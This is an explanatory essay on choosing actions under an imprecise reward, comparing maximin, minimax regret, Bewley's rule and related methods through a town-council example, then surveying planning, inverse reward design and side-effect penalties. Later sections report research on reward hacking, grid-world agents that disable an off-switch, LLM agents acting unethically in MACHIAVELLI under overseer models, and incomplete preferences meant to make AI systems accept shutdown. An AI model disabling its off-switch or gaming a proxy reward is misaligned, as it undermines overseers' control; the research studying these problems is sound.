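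Gilboa and colleagues consider caution much more demanding than consistency. Without caution, the person can apply maximin to a subset of the original set of distributions. If she must also satisfy the full independence axiom, that subset contains only one distribution, so maximin reduces to averaging.

Averaging has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It takes every member of the set into account and always chooses an E-admissible option. But it reduces the set to a single reward function, and the choice may depend on weights that nobody can justify. The town builds a clinic if health has a weight of 0.51, and a park if it has a weight of 0.49. An optimizer that receives only the average has no record of how close the decision was, or that the set contained a reward function under which its choice is worth nothing.

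### Bewley's default

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that leaves preferences incomplete. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, describes a decision maker who abandons the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution in the set. If postponement is the status quo, the town can switch to small works, which are better under every reward function. The clinic does not qualify because it scores 0 for recreation and postponement scores 3.

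Under this rule, the council never makes a change that is a loss under any reward function in the set. But the outcome depends heavily on the default. If the council had already approved the clinic, the rule would keep it, since no other option scores higher under r1. Whoever chooses the default may therefore decide the outcome. Postponing the decision may not be neutral either, for example if the budget expires at the end of the year.

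The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the set grows. If a change has a 90 percent chance of being an improvement under each of 20 reward functions, independently, it has only about a 12 percent chance of being an improvement under all 20. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, raise the same concern about maximin. If an AI system judges its actions by their effects on dozens of objectives, almost any action will look harmful by at least one of them, so the system will usually choose "no action".

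### Regret depends on the menu

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Regan and Boutilier (2012), credits minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier apply it to whole policies. They prefer it to maximin because it penalises a choice under a reward function only if another option scores better under that function. Maximin can reject an option for scoring badly under a reward function under which every option scores badly. Minimax regret also limits the possible loss. If the council chooses small works, no other option can turn out to be more than 6 points better.

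The two rules lead to different choices when the council's only options are small works and a clinic with a playground (A′), which scores (10, 3). Under maximin, the council chooses small works, because its lowest score is 4 and the lowest score for A′ is 3. Under minimax regret, it chooses A′, which is at most one point worse than small works but could be six points better.

| Option | r1 | r2 | Lowest score | Largest regret without the park | Largest regret with the park |
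|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′: clinic with playground | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C: small works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B: park | 0 | 10 | 0 | not available | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the council now chooses small works. The park raises the best available recreation score from 4 to 10, so A′ falls 7 points short under r2, up from 1 point. Adding the park changes the council's choice even though the council does not choose the park. Under maximin, the council chooses small works with or without the park.

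The change is also odd from Levi's point of view. Minimax regret rejects small works when the park is unavailable, even though they are the best option for weights on health below 1/7. It chooses them once the park is available, when they are no longer best under any weight.

Levi's approach also depends on the menu. He allows a secondary rule for choosing among E-admissible options, such as picking the one whose lowest score is highest. Without the park, both options are E-admissible, and this tie-break selects small works. With the park, small works are no longer E-admissible, and the tie-break selects A′. Minimax regret changes in the opposite direction, from A′ to small works, when the park is added. Levi accepts that his approach violates the usual consistency conditions, but argues that they assume a single overall ranking, which someone with indeterminate values does not have.

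*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early study of the axioms that different decision rules satisfy. One axiom, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call row adjunction, requires that when a new option is added, the decision maker either chooses it or keeps the previous choice. Minimax regret violates this axiom. This is a practical problem if somebody can influence which options are considered, since a supporter of small works could get them chosen by proposing a park that nobody intends to build. The same can happen by chance in best-of-n sampling, where the options are the responses the language model happened to generate. An extra response that is excellent under one reward function and terrible under another could change which of the other responses is chosen.

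Menu dependence may not always be irrational. If the park is really available, choosing A′ means giving up seven points of recreation that the town could have had, and some people would consider that loss relevant. This defence does not apply if the park was listed only to affect the calculation.

### Zeros and units

Maximin treats 4 points of health as equal to 4 points of recreation. The planner can test how much each rule relies on such assumptions by changing r2's scores without changing its ranking of the options. She could add 20 points to every recreation score or double them all. Either way, r2 still ranks the park above small works, then postponement, then the clinic.

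| Rule | Original scores | Add 20 to r2 | Double r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Maximin | C | A | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |
| Equal-weight averaging | A or B | A or B | B |
| Bewley's rule, default D | C | C | C |

With 20 points added, small works score (4, 24) and the clinic (10, 20). Every option's lowest score now comes from r1, so recreation no longer affects the choice under maximin, which selects the clinic. TU Delft list this as a violation of "bonus invariance", the principle that a bonus you receive whatever you do should not affect your choice. The Hurwicz criterion also violates it.

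Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which option minimax regret chooses. The rule compares each option with the best one under the same reward function, so the constant cancels. In effect, it applies maximin after shifting each reward function so that its best option scores zero. Its choice therefore depends on which options are available, since a new option can become the best one and change the shift. Doubling r2, however, makes minimax regret choose the park, because small works can now fall 12 points short of the park, while the park still falls at most 10 points short of the clinic.

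Doubling r2 doesn't change maximin's choice here, but it can in other cases. In the choice between A′ and small works, doubling r2 changes the scores to (10, 6) and (4, 8), and maximin switches to A′. Dominance, E-admissibility and Bewley's rule give the same results after either change because they use only each reward function's ranking of the options, and neither change affects how r1 or r2 ranks options or lotteries.

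If a reward set includes only part of the range between r1 and r2, the planner has to convert the set's limits when she changes the units of either reward. A limit of 0.7 on the weight for health sets a different trade-off if the new units double the recreation scores.

These problems matter because the zero and unit of a learned reward are often arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does no harm when the system has only one reward model. But if developers train one model on comparisons about health and another on comparisons about recreation, the data do not determine how the two zeros relate. Adding a constant to one model's scores may then change the answer maximin gives, even though both models fit their training data as well as before. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes a unit, but this unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters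 to them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler avoid the difficulty because their model has a single utility function, and only the probabilities vary. Adding a constant to that function changes every act's lowest expected utility by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Their axioms also rely on sure outcomes, which have the same utility whatever the facts turn out to be. Small works score 4 under both rewards, which makes them look like a sure outcome, but they score 4 and 24 after the planner adds 20 points to r2. Gilboa and colleagues explicitly assume that the person can rank all sure outcomes, so their argument for maximin applies to uncertainty about facts, and it applies to a town that disagrees about values only if somebody supplies a common scale.

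Some quantities have a natural zero. Smith and colleagues point out that measures of harm or of broken constraints equal zero when nothing has gone wrong. More generally, they assign a value of zero to taking no action, so the sign of a score shows whether an action is better or worse than doing nothing. Their favoured rule transforms each score x into ln(x + 1) if it is positive and 1 − exp(−x) if it is not, then adds up the results. A loss therefore counts for more than a gain of the same size, and each further unit of gain adds less.

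This rule is a compromise between maximin and averaging. It ranks A′ above small works, by 3.78 to 3.22, because a gain of six points in health outweighs a loss of one in recreation. In tests on small grid worlds, it learned faster than an earlier method based on thresholds. But it requires a meaningful zero and comparable units. In the original town example, for instance, it chooses small works, but adding 20 points to r2 makes it choose the clinic.

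The council could assign postponement a reward of zero in every reward function so that arbitrary constants don't affect maximin, but it would still have to decide how much recreation is worth one point of health. It could avoid that question by using dominance or E-admissibility, which leave several options open, or Bewley's rule, which relies on a default.

### Who decides what belongs in the set

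The outcome also depends on which reward functions the council includes. Suppose the plot's neighbours ask for a third function, r3, that measures quiet. It gives the clinic 1 point, the park 6, small works 0 because they would need two building sites, and postponement 5. If the council adds r3 to the set, along with all its averages with r1 and r2, maximin chooses postponement, the only option whose lowest score is above zero. Bewley's rule also stays with postponement, minimax regret still chooses small works, and averaging with equal weights chooses the park.

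Under maximin, adding a reward function can lower an option's lowest score but never raise it. A small group can therefore block a project by getting one function into the set. Excluding functions can be just as decisive, because without r2 and r3 almost every rule would choose the clinic.

Who should decide which reward functions belong in the set depends on what the set represents. If it represents ignorance about someone's values, the evidence should determine its members. Regan and Boutilier list three sources of constraints: limits that a user or expert states in advance, answers to questions, and observed behaviour. Even then, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be to exclude a reward function. Gilboa and colleagues compare this decision to choosing a significance level in a statistical test, and regard it as ultimately subjective.

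If the set represents a person's unresolved values, it should contain every evaluation that she has not ruled out. For a group, Seidenfeld describes Levi's proposal to combine all the members' sets and include the averages of their evaluations, so that the group starts from a neutral position. Neither this proposal nor any decision rule can determine who belongs to the group, so the council would still have to decide whether to count people from neighbouring villages who would use the clinic.

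The size of the set could also depend on the stakes. Hill describes a person who has a family of nested sets of probability distributions and uses a larger set when more is at stake. The larger sets reflect judgements she holds with more confidence. The council might use weights from 0.45 to 0.55 to decide where to put a bench, and from 0.3 to 0.7 to decide what to do with the whole plot. As before, maximin chooses small works with the wider range and the clinic or the park with the narrower one. This approach separates two decisions that a single set combines. The residents' answers can determine how confident the council should be in each range, while the council, which is accountable to them, decides how much confidence a choice of this importance requires.

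## Planning over time with an imprecise reward

The council can compare four options in a table, but an agent that acts over many steps has to choose a whole policy. Even with 10 states and 5 actions, there are about 9.8 million policies that assign one action to each state. The agent needs a way to search them without scoring each one under every reward function in the set.

Regan and Boutilier developed a method for planning with an imprecise reward using minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the most a choice can fall short of the best available option. They also used the calculation to decide which questions to ask about the reward.

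### Regret for whole policies

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the discounted counts written d(s, a) in the argument about average rewards. A policy's expected reward under r is the sum of f(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, written r·f.

A list of frequencies describes a policy only if the visits to each state match the visits that lead into it, after allowing for the starting state and the discount. These conditions are linear equations, so a linear program, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints, can search all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

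The reward set is a polytope, and each of its flat sides corresponds to a linear constraint on the rewards. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments with random problems, each state-action pair starts with a lower and an upper limit on its reward, so the polytope starts as a box with one dimension per pair.

They define minimax regret in three stages, where f and g are policies and r is a reward function in the set:

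1. Regret(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f). This is how far f falls short of the best policy under r.
2. MaxRegret(f) = max over r of Regret(f, r). This is the largest shortfall under any reward function in the set.
3. MinimaxRegret = min over f of MaxRegret(f). The policy that achieves this minimum is the one to choose.

### One reward for the whole plan

In the second stage, we can imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the reward function that gives it the lowest score. The adversary must use the same function for the whole plan. Suppose the council funds one programme a year for two years. A health programme scores (10, 0), a recreation programme (0, 10) and small works (4, 4), and the scores from the two years add up.

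| Plan | Total under r1 | Total under r2 | Largest regret, same reward both years | Largest regret, new reward each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health both years | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Health, then recreation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Small works both years | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

If the reward stays the same, alternating between the programmes is the best plan. It also guarantees each side of the town ten points, which a coin toss between the clinic and the park could not do. But if the adversary can change the reward each year, alternating looks much worse, because the adversary can choose a reward that counts only recreation in the health year and only health in the recreation year. No resident has such values, and guarding against them would lead the council to choose small works.

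Many planning methods work backwards one step at a time and treat each step separately. Regan and Boutilier could not compute minimax regret this way because the adversary could then change the reward at every step, so they needed a calculation that covers the whole plan.

### The adversary loop

The calculation is a linear program with one constraint for each combination of a reward function r and a rival policy g:

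minimise δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every g and every r in the set.

Only the corners of the polytope matter, and for each corner only the best policy under that reward function. The town's set has two corners, r1 and r2, so the program is tiny. But a box with 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only when they need them:

1. Find the policy f with the smallest δ under the constraints collected so far.
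2. Find the reward function and rival policy that give f the largest regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than δ, stop, because f violates no constraint. Otherwise, add the new constraint and return to step 1.

In the two-year example, suppose the only constraint so far compares the plan with health in both years under r1. The planner picks health in both years, which has no regret under r1. The adversary then finds a shortfall of 20 under r2, compared with recreation in both years. With both constraints, the planner alternates between health and recreation, and δ is 10. The adversary cannot find a larger shortfall, so the loop ends.

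Most of the computation is in step 2, because the adversary chooses the reward and the rival policy together. This requires an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values made it much faster, with an average error well under 10 percent. However, the fast version can miss the worst reward function, so its δ may be lower than the true minimax regret. A system that reported this δ as a guarantee could therefore understate the possible regret.

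### Questions that could change the plan

If the minimax regret is still too high, the planner can ask for more information. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the reward for taking action a in state s at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval. Either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so the question can be a choice between two outcomes, one of which is a lottery.

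They compare two ways of deciding which pair to ask about. One always halves the widest interval. The other, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy or the adversary's rival policy visits that pair, then asks about the pair with the largest product. For example, if a pair's interval is 8 points wide and both policies visit the pair 0.1 times, the product is 0.8. If another pair's interval is 2 points wide and either policy visits that pair 5 times, the product is 10. The planner asks about the second pair, despite its narrower interval, because it has more influence on the regret.

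They tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. The current solution strategy brought regret to zero in under 100 questions on average, when the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Always halving the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. Under the current solution strategy, most pairs got no questions and a few important ones got up to eight. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions mostly served to prove it.

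A larger test divided three units of computing resources between two servers with changing demand. It had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only about 12 percent of the pairs. When Regan and Boutilier used maximin instead of minimax regret to pick the policies that guide the questions, the questions covered 68 percent of them.

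An agent may therefore need to resolve only a small part of the reward set to act well. Once the largest regret is zero, the agent's policy is optimal under every reward function still in the set. The agent still doesn't know what the person thinks about the pairs it never asked about, so it will need to ask more questions if the environment changes and it starts visiting them.

The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is close to b. This is reasonable if the person sees almost no difference between the outcomes, but if she cannot compare them, this reading would shrink an interval that should stay wide.

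Two methods from 2026 also choose questions whose answers affect the plan. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, consider an agent that has a large record of past behaviour but can obtain only a few reward labels. They prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of an optimal policy, which depends on how uncertain the reward is in the states that policy would visit. Since nobody knows that policy in advance, their method labels uncertain states from which the agent can reach the states that currently look most valuable. With few labels, it performed nearly as well as full labelling in a variety of tasks.

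In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare two trajectories, which are records of what a robot does over time. Their method samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far and plans a trajectory for each. It also changes the setting, for example from grass to gravel, to bring out differences between the reward functions. Unlike Regan and Boutilier, they choose the comparison that would reveal the most about the reward, whether or not the answer would change the current plan. This makes sense for a robot that will work in many places.

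### How many policies could be best

Another way to simplify the adversary's problem is to list its possible rival policies in advance. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call a policy nondominated if it is best under at least one reward function in the set, which is E-admissibility applied to policies. The adversary's rival is always nondominated, because it is best under the reward function the adversary picks. Given a complete list of nondominated policies, the planner can replace the hard integer program with one easy linear program for each policy.

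The nondominated policies divide the reward set into regions. The town's original choice has two regions, because the clinic is best when the weight on health is above 0.5 and the park is best when it is below. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region and crosses each boundary into the neighboring region until it finds no new policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which makes it far faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier.

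The difficulty is that there can be a great many of them. In theory, every policy that assigns one action to each state could be nondominated, which for 64 states and 5 actions means about 5 × 10⁴⁴ policies. Oh and Kim found far fewer in random problems with 5 actions, but the number rose quickly:

| States | Dimensions of the reward set | Average number of nondominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 |
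| 32 | 3 | 716 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 |

Adding one dimension to the reward set multiplied the number of policies by more than eight. A complete list of policies is therefore practical only when a few features determine the reward, as health and recreation do for the town. Even then, most of the list may be unnecessary. An approximate version of the algorithm took 33 seconds to find about 840 of the 10,697 policies, which was enough to come within 1 percent of the minimax regret.

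### Larger problems

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give an exact algorithm for finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across a finite list of candidate environments, which can differ in their rewards, transition probabilities or both. They consider only policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and prove that the problem is NP-hard for these policies. Their algorithm avoids checking most policies individually by ruling out groups of them at once. Within five minutes, it found a provably optimal policy for 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

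In one test, the candidates differed only in the costs of repairing and replacing a machine, so the uncertainty was entirely about the reward. The algorithm solved versions with about 500 states or with 100 candidates in roughly 100 seconds. But it did not finish within five minutes on a grid of 64 squares with five possible layouts of holes, so the number of states predicts difficulty poorly.

Lutz and colleagues also let the planner prepare several policies and pick one after learning which candidate reward function is the true one. Adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, and in two of the six kinds of problem it eliminated regret. The town could prepare plans for both a clinic and a park, then hold a vote to find its weighting. Whatever the weighting, one of the two plans would be best, so no regret would remain. This works if the town has a weighting that the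 planner doesn't know, but if the town's values are incomplete, there is no weighting for a vote to reveal.

Methods for much larger problems usually change the reward set to make the calculation easier. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many fast methods let the reward vary independently in each state. When the agent visits new states as it goes, this gives the adversary the same freedom that made small works look best in the two-year example. These methods are therefore faster, but they guard against combinations of values that nobody holds.

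The same work describes a proof that penalties on a policy, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, can act as protection against some changes in the reward. The KL penalty in language model training can be read this way. Let π be the trained model and π₀ the starting model, and suppose an adversary can subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response y, subject to the limit

E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

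The most the adversary can then subtract from π's expected reward is β × KL(π, π₀). Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is therefore the same as applying maximin to all the reward functions r − Δ that the limit allows. The adversary can subtract at most about 0.7β from a response that the starting model gives half the time, but up to about 14β from one that it gives once in a million. The penalty therefore protects against large errors in the reward for rare responses, but only small errors for common ones. The penalty doesn't depend on evidence about which rewards people might hold.

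*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a set of reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy reward. A formula gives the worst function in the set, so training doesn't need to search for it. The main obstacle is estimating the policy's visitation frequencies, which are easy to calculate only in small problems. The paper suggests minimax regret as an extension for cases where the correlation is unknown. *PAGAR* (2023) already applies minimax regret to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations that fit many reward functions.

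### Treating a stated reward as evidence

So far, the planner has known which rewards are uncertain. But a designer may leave something out of a reward function without noticing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she had in mind.

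One example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer has only thought about grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't assign lava a sensible value. A robot that optimizes the function as written may drive straight through lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. They assume she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

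P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is always zero there and its weight has no effect on the formula. The agent therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if the designer wrote a lava weight of zero.

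This uncertainty makes no difference if the agent only maximises the average reward. Suppose a shortcut saves 6 points but crosses one lava square, which could be worth anything from −10 to 10. The square's average value is zero, so the agent takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior distribution and maximise the worst case among them. The shortcut then scores 6 − 10 = −4, so the agent goes around the lava.

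"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but in the test one sensor mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target. In a harder version, the agent saw only 50 numbers per square and had no feature for lava. Agents that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than agents that took the stated reward literally. Both kinds of agent did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agents did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a linear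 function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to infer the reward and estimate the uncertainty about it.

Planning worked better when the worst weights could differ at each step than when one set of weights applied to the whole path, although it was also more pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they had only a limited sample of weights. A single set would have to give a low reward to every type of terrain at once to account for every danger on a path, and the sample might not contain such a set.

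The worst case also depends on where each reward function puts its zero. If the designer shifts the features so that one action always scores zero, the agent will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled weight. This is Bewley's rule with the zero-scoring action as the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average features from the training environment worked best. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

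The main weakness is that the agent avoids anything new, whether good or bad. If the designer never thought of a pot of gold, its value is as uncertain as that of lava, so the agent would avoid it too. The method also fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward, and its repeated planning is too slow for complex environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to progress, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one posterior distribution. It then plans with the average reward, and acknowledges that this ignores the remaining uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returns to cautious planning. *Repairing Reward Functions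 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and corrects it with people's comparisons of trajectories. The trajectories come from a trusted reference policy and from the policy that is best under the corrected reward. Its analysis suggests that choosing trajectories this way can work almost as well as searching for the most informative comparison, if both policies could still be optimal under the true reward.

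### Preserving the ability to do other things

Inverse reward design needs a set of reward functions that includes something close to the true one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses many reward functions without this assumption. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary rewards. The auxiliary rewards don't represent anyone's values and can be random. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many possible goals, so it probably interferes with the true one.

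Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest expected total the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅), and

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the stated reward and λ sets the level of caution. Suppose a robot could earn 50 under each of two auxiliary rewards by doing nothing. A shortcut earns 1 point but breaks a machine, which lowers one of these values to 10. A slower route earns 0.9 and changes the values by only 2 in total. With λ = 0.67, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.73 and the slower route about 0.89, so the robot takes the slower route.

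Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent only for becoming less able to reach other states. They also tried versions of AUP that measured change from the starting state, measured change from a world in which the agent had never acted, or penalised only decreases. A "model-free" version looked one step ahead, while the full version used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead.

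| Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | ordinary |
| Bumping into a person | ordinary |
| Disabling an off-switch | ordinary, relative reachability, model-free AUP, starting-state AUP, decrease-only AUP |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | relative reachability, never-acted AUP |
| Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person | starting-state AUP |

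Only full AUP passed all five tests. In the vase test, the vase breaks if the agent never acts. An agent that measures change from that outcome receives a penalty for as long as the rescued vase is intact, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back where it will break. Full AUP removes this incentive by comparing acting with doing nothing at each step.

The off-switch test showed that a one-step penalty can underestimate delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Full AUP looks far enough ahead to account for the shutdown, but it needs a good model of the environment.

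The results also depend on λ. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ, because it ended the episode and removed all of the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

Later work moved beyond small grids and changed what the agent preserves. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This reward could lead the agent to interfere with other people, for instance by stopping someone from eating a meal so that the food stays available. The paper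 therefore counts only tasks that would have remained possible under a default course of action, and proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when outcomes are certain. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that both approaches measure the agent's own abilities. If a robot blocks a staircase it cannot climb, its own options may hardly change, but people lose access to the floor above.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP for language model agents. Calculating the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward is impractical for these agents, so the paper replaces these values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a safe default action.

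They also adjust λ automatically by adding η(loss − α) to it after each step, where α is the target violation rate and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation. They prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as the default action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

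They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which players can gain points by acting unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
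| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15 percent, the agent earned about as much reward as with no penalty while committing about 40 percent fewer violations. Stricter targets reduce the reward more. The method becomes more cautious only after it detects a violation, and in this test another language model detected the violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation may be unacceptable.

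## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited or will be completed

An agent that cannot rank some options can end up worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the council has approved a clinic with a garden, A+ = (11, 1). A developer offers to swap it for the park, B = (0, 10), and then to swap the park for a plain clinic, A = (10, 0). The council cannot rank the park against either clinic, so its preferences allow both swaps. If it makes both, it has lost the garden and is one point worse off under both r1 and r2.

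A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent with less than it could have kept for free, even though it knew about all the offers in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete. AI researchers care about this because if agents with incomplete preferences keep losing things they value, a capable AI system may end up with complete preferences. A reward set would then no longer accurately describe what it wants.

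The money pump works on rules that leave some pairs of options unranked, such as dominance. A council that used maximin would keep A+, because its lowest score is 1, while the park and the plain clinic both have a lowest score of 0.

### From a possible loss to a certain one

The two swaps do not reliably exploit the council, because its preferences allow the loss but don't require it. If the council tosses a coin over each offer, it will make both swaps only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time it will take the park and keep it, which the developer may not want.

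Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series in which a cautious agent is certain to lose. His principle of caution is that an agent should not take a path that might end in something worse than a guaranteed alternative and cannot end in anything better. In the town's version, the council starts with A+ and receives up to four offers, ending when it accepts one. B+ is again the park with the first-aid post.

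| Offer | If the council accepts | If it refuses, it may end with | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clinic with half a garden (10.5, 0.5) | A or B+ | accept |
| 2 | A: plain clinic (10, 0) | B+ | either |
| 3 | B+: park with first-aid post (1, 11) | B or A+ | accept |
| 4 | B: plain park (0, 10) | A+ | either |

The council works backwards from the last offer. It cannot rank B against A+, so it might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the plain park, which is worse than B+, and could not lead to anything better than B+, so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it would then choose between A and B+, which it cannot rank. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the plain clinic and could not lead to anything better than half a garden. So the council accepts half a garden, although it could have kept the whole garden by refusing every offer.

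This argument assumes that the council knows the whole series and can predict its own choices. It also assumes that if two options stay unranked when one of them gets slightly worse, they can also stay unranked when the other does. The most contested assumption, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At offer 4, the council therefore cannot count its refusal of a better park as a reason against the plain one. Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost.

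He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan unless they preferred to abandon it. The council could then plan to keep A+ and refuse offer 4, since it does not prefer the plain park. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan at that point. The council might have planned against ending with B only because B+ was available, and it no longer is.

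This objection concerns what rationality requires. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown, asks instead what advanced systems will do. For his purpose, an agent only needs to be able to follow a policy that avoids the loss, even if rationality would permit abandoning that policy.

### Accepting only improvements

One such policy is to keep what you have unless an offer is better. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) interprets a missing preference this way and compares the agent to a committee in which each member has a utility function and vetoes any change that lowers it. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that finitely many members are enough if there are finitely many options. The town's committee needs two members, one for r1 and one for r2. The policy resembles Bewley's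 rule, with the current holding as the default.

The health member vetoes swapping A+ for B, so the two-swap pump fails. But suppose the committee starts with the plain clinic (A), and the developer offers to swap it for the park (B) and then the park for A+. The health member vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A and misses out on A+, which is better under both rewards. *A Stylized Dialogue on John Wentworth's Claims About Markets* (2023) had already raised the general objection that agents whose preferences depend on their path pass up gains.

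### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley proposes a policy in which an agent remembers the options it has turned down and never chooses anything worse than one of them. A council following this policy that has swapped A+ for the park will refuse the plain clinic, because the plain clinic is worse than A+. It keeps the park, which it does not rank below A+.

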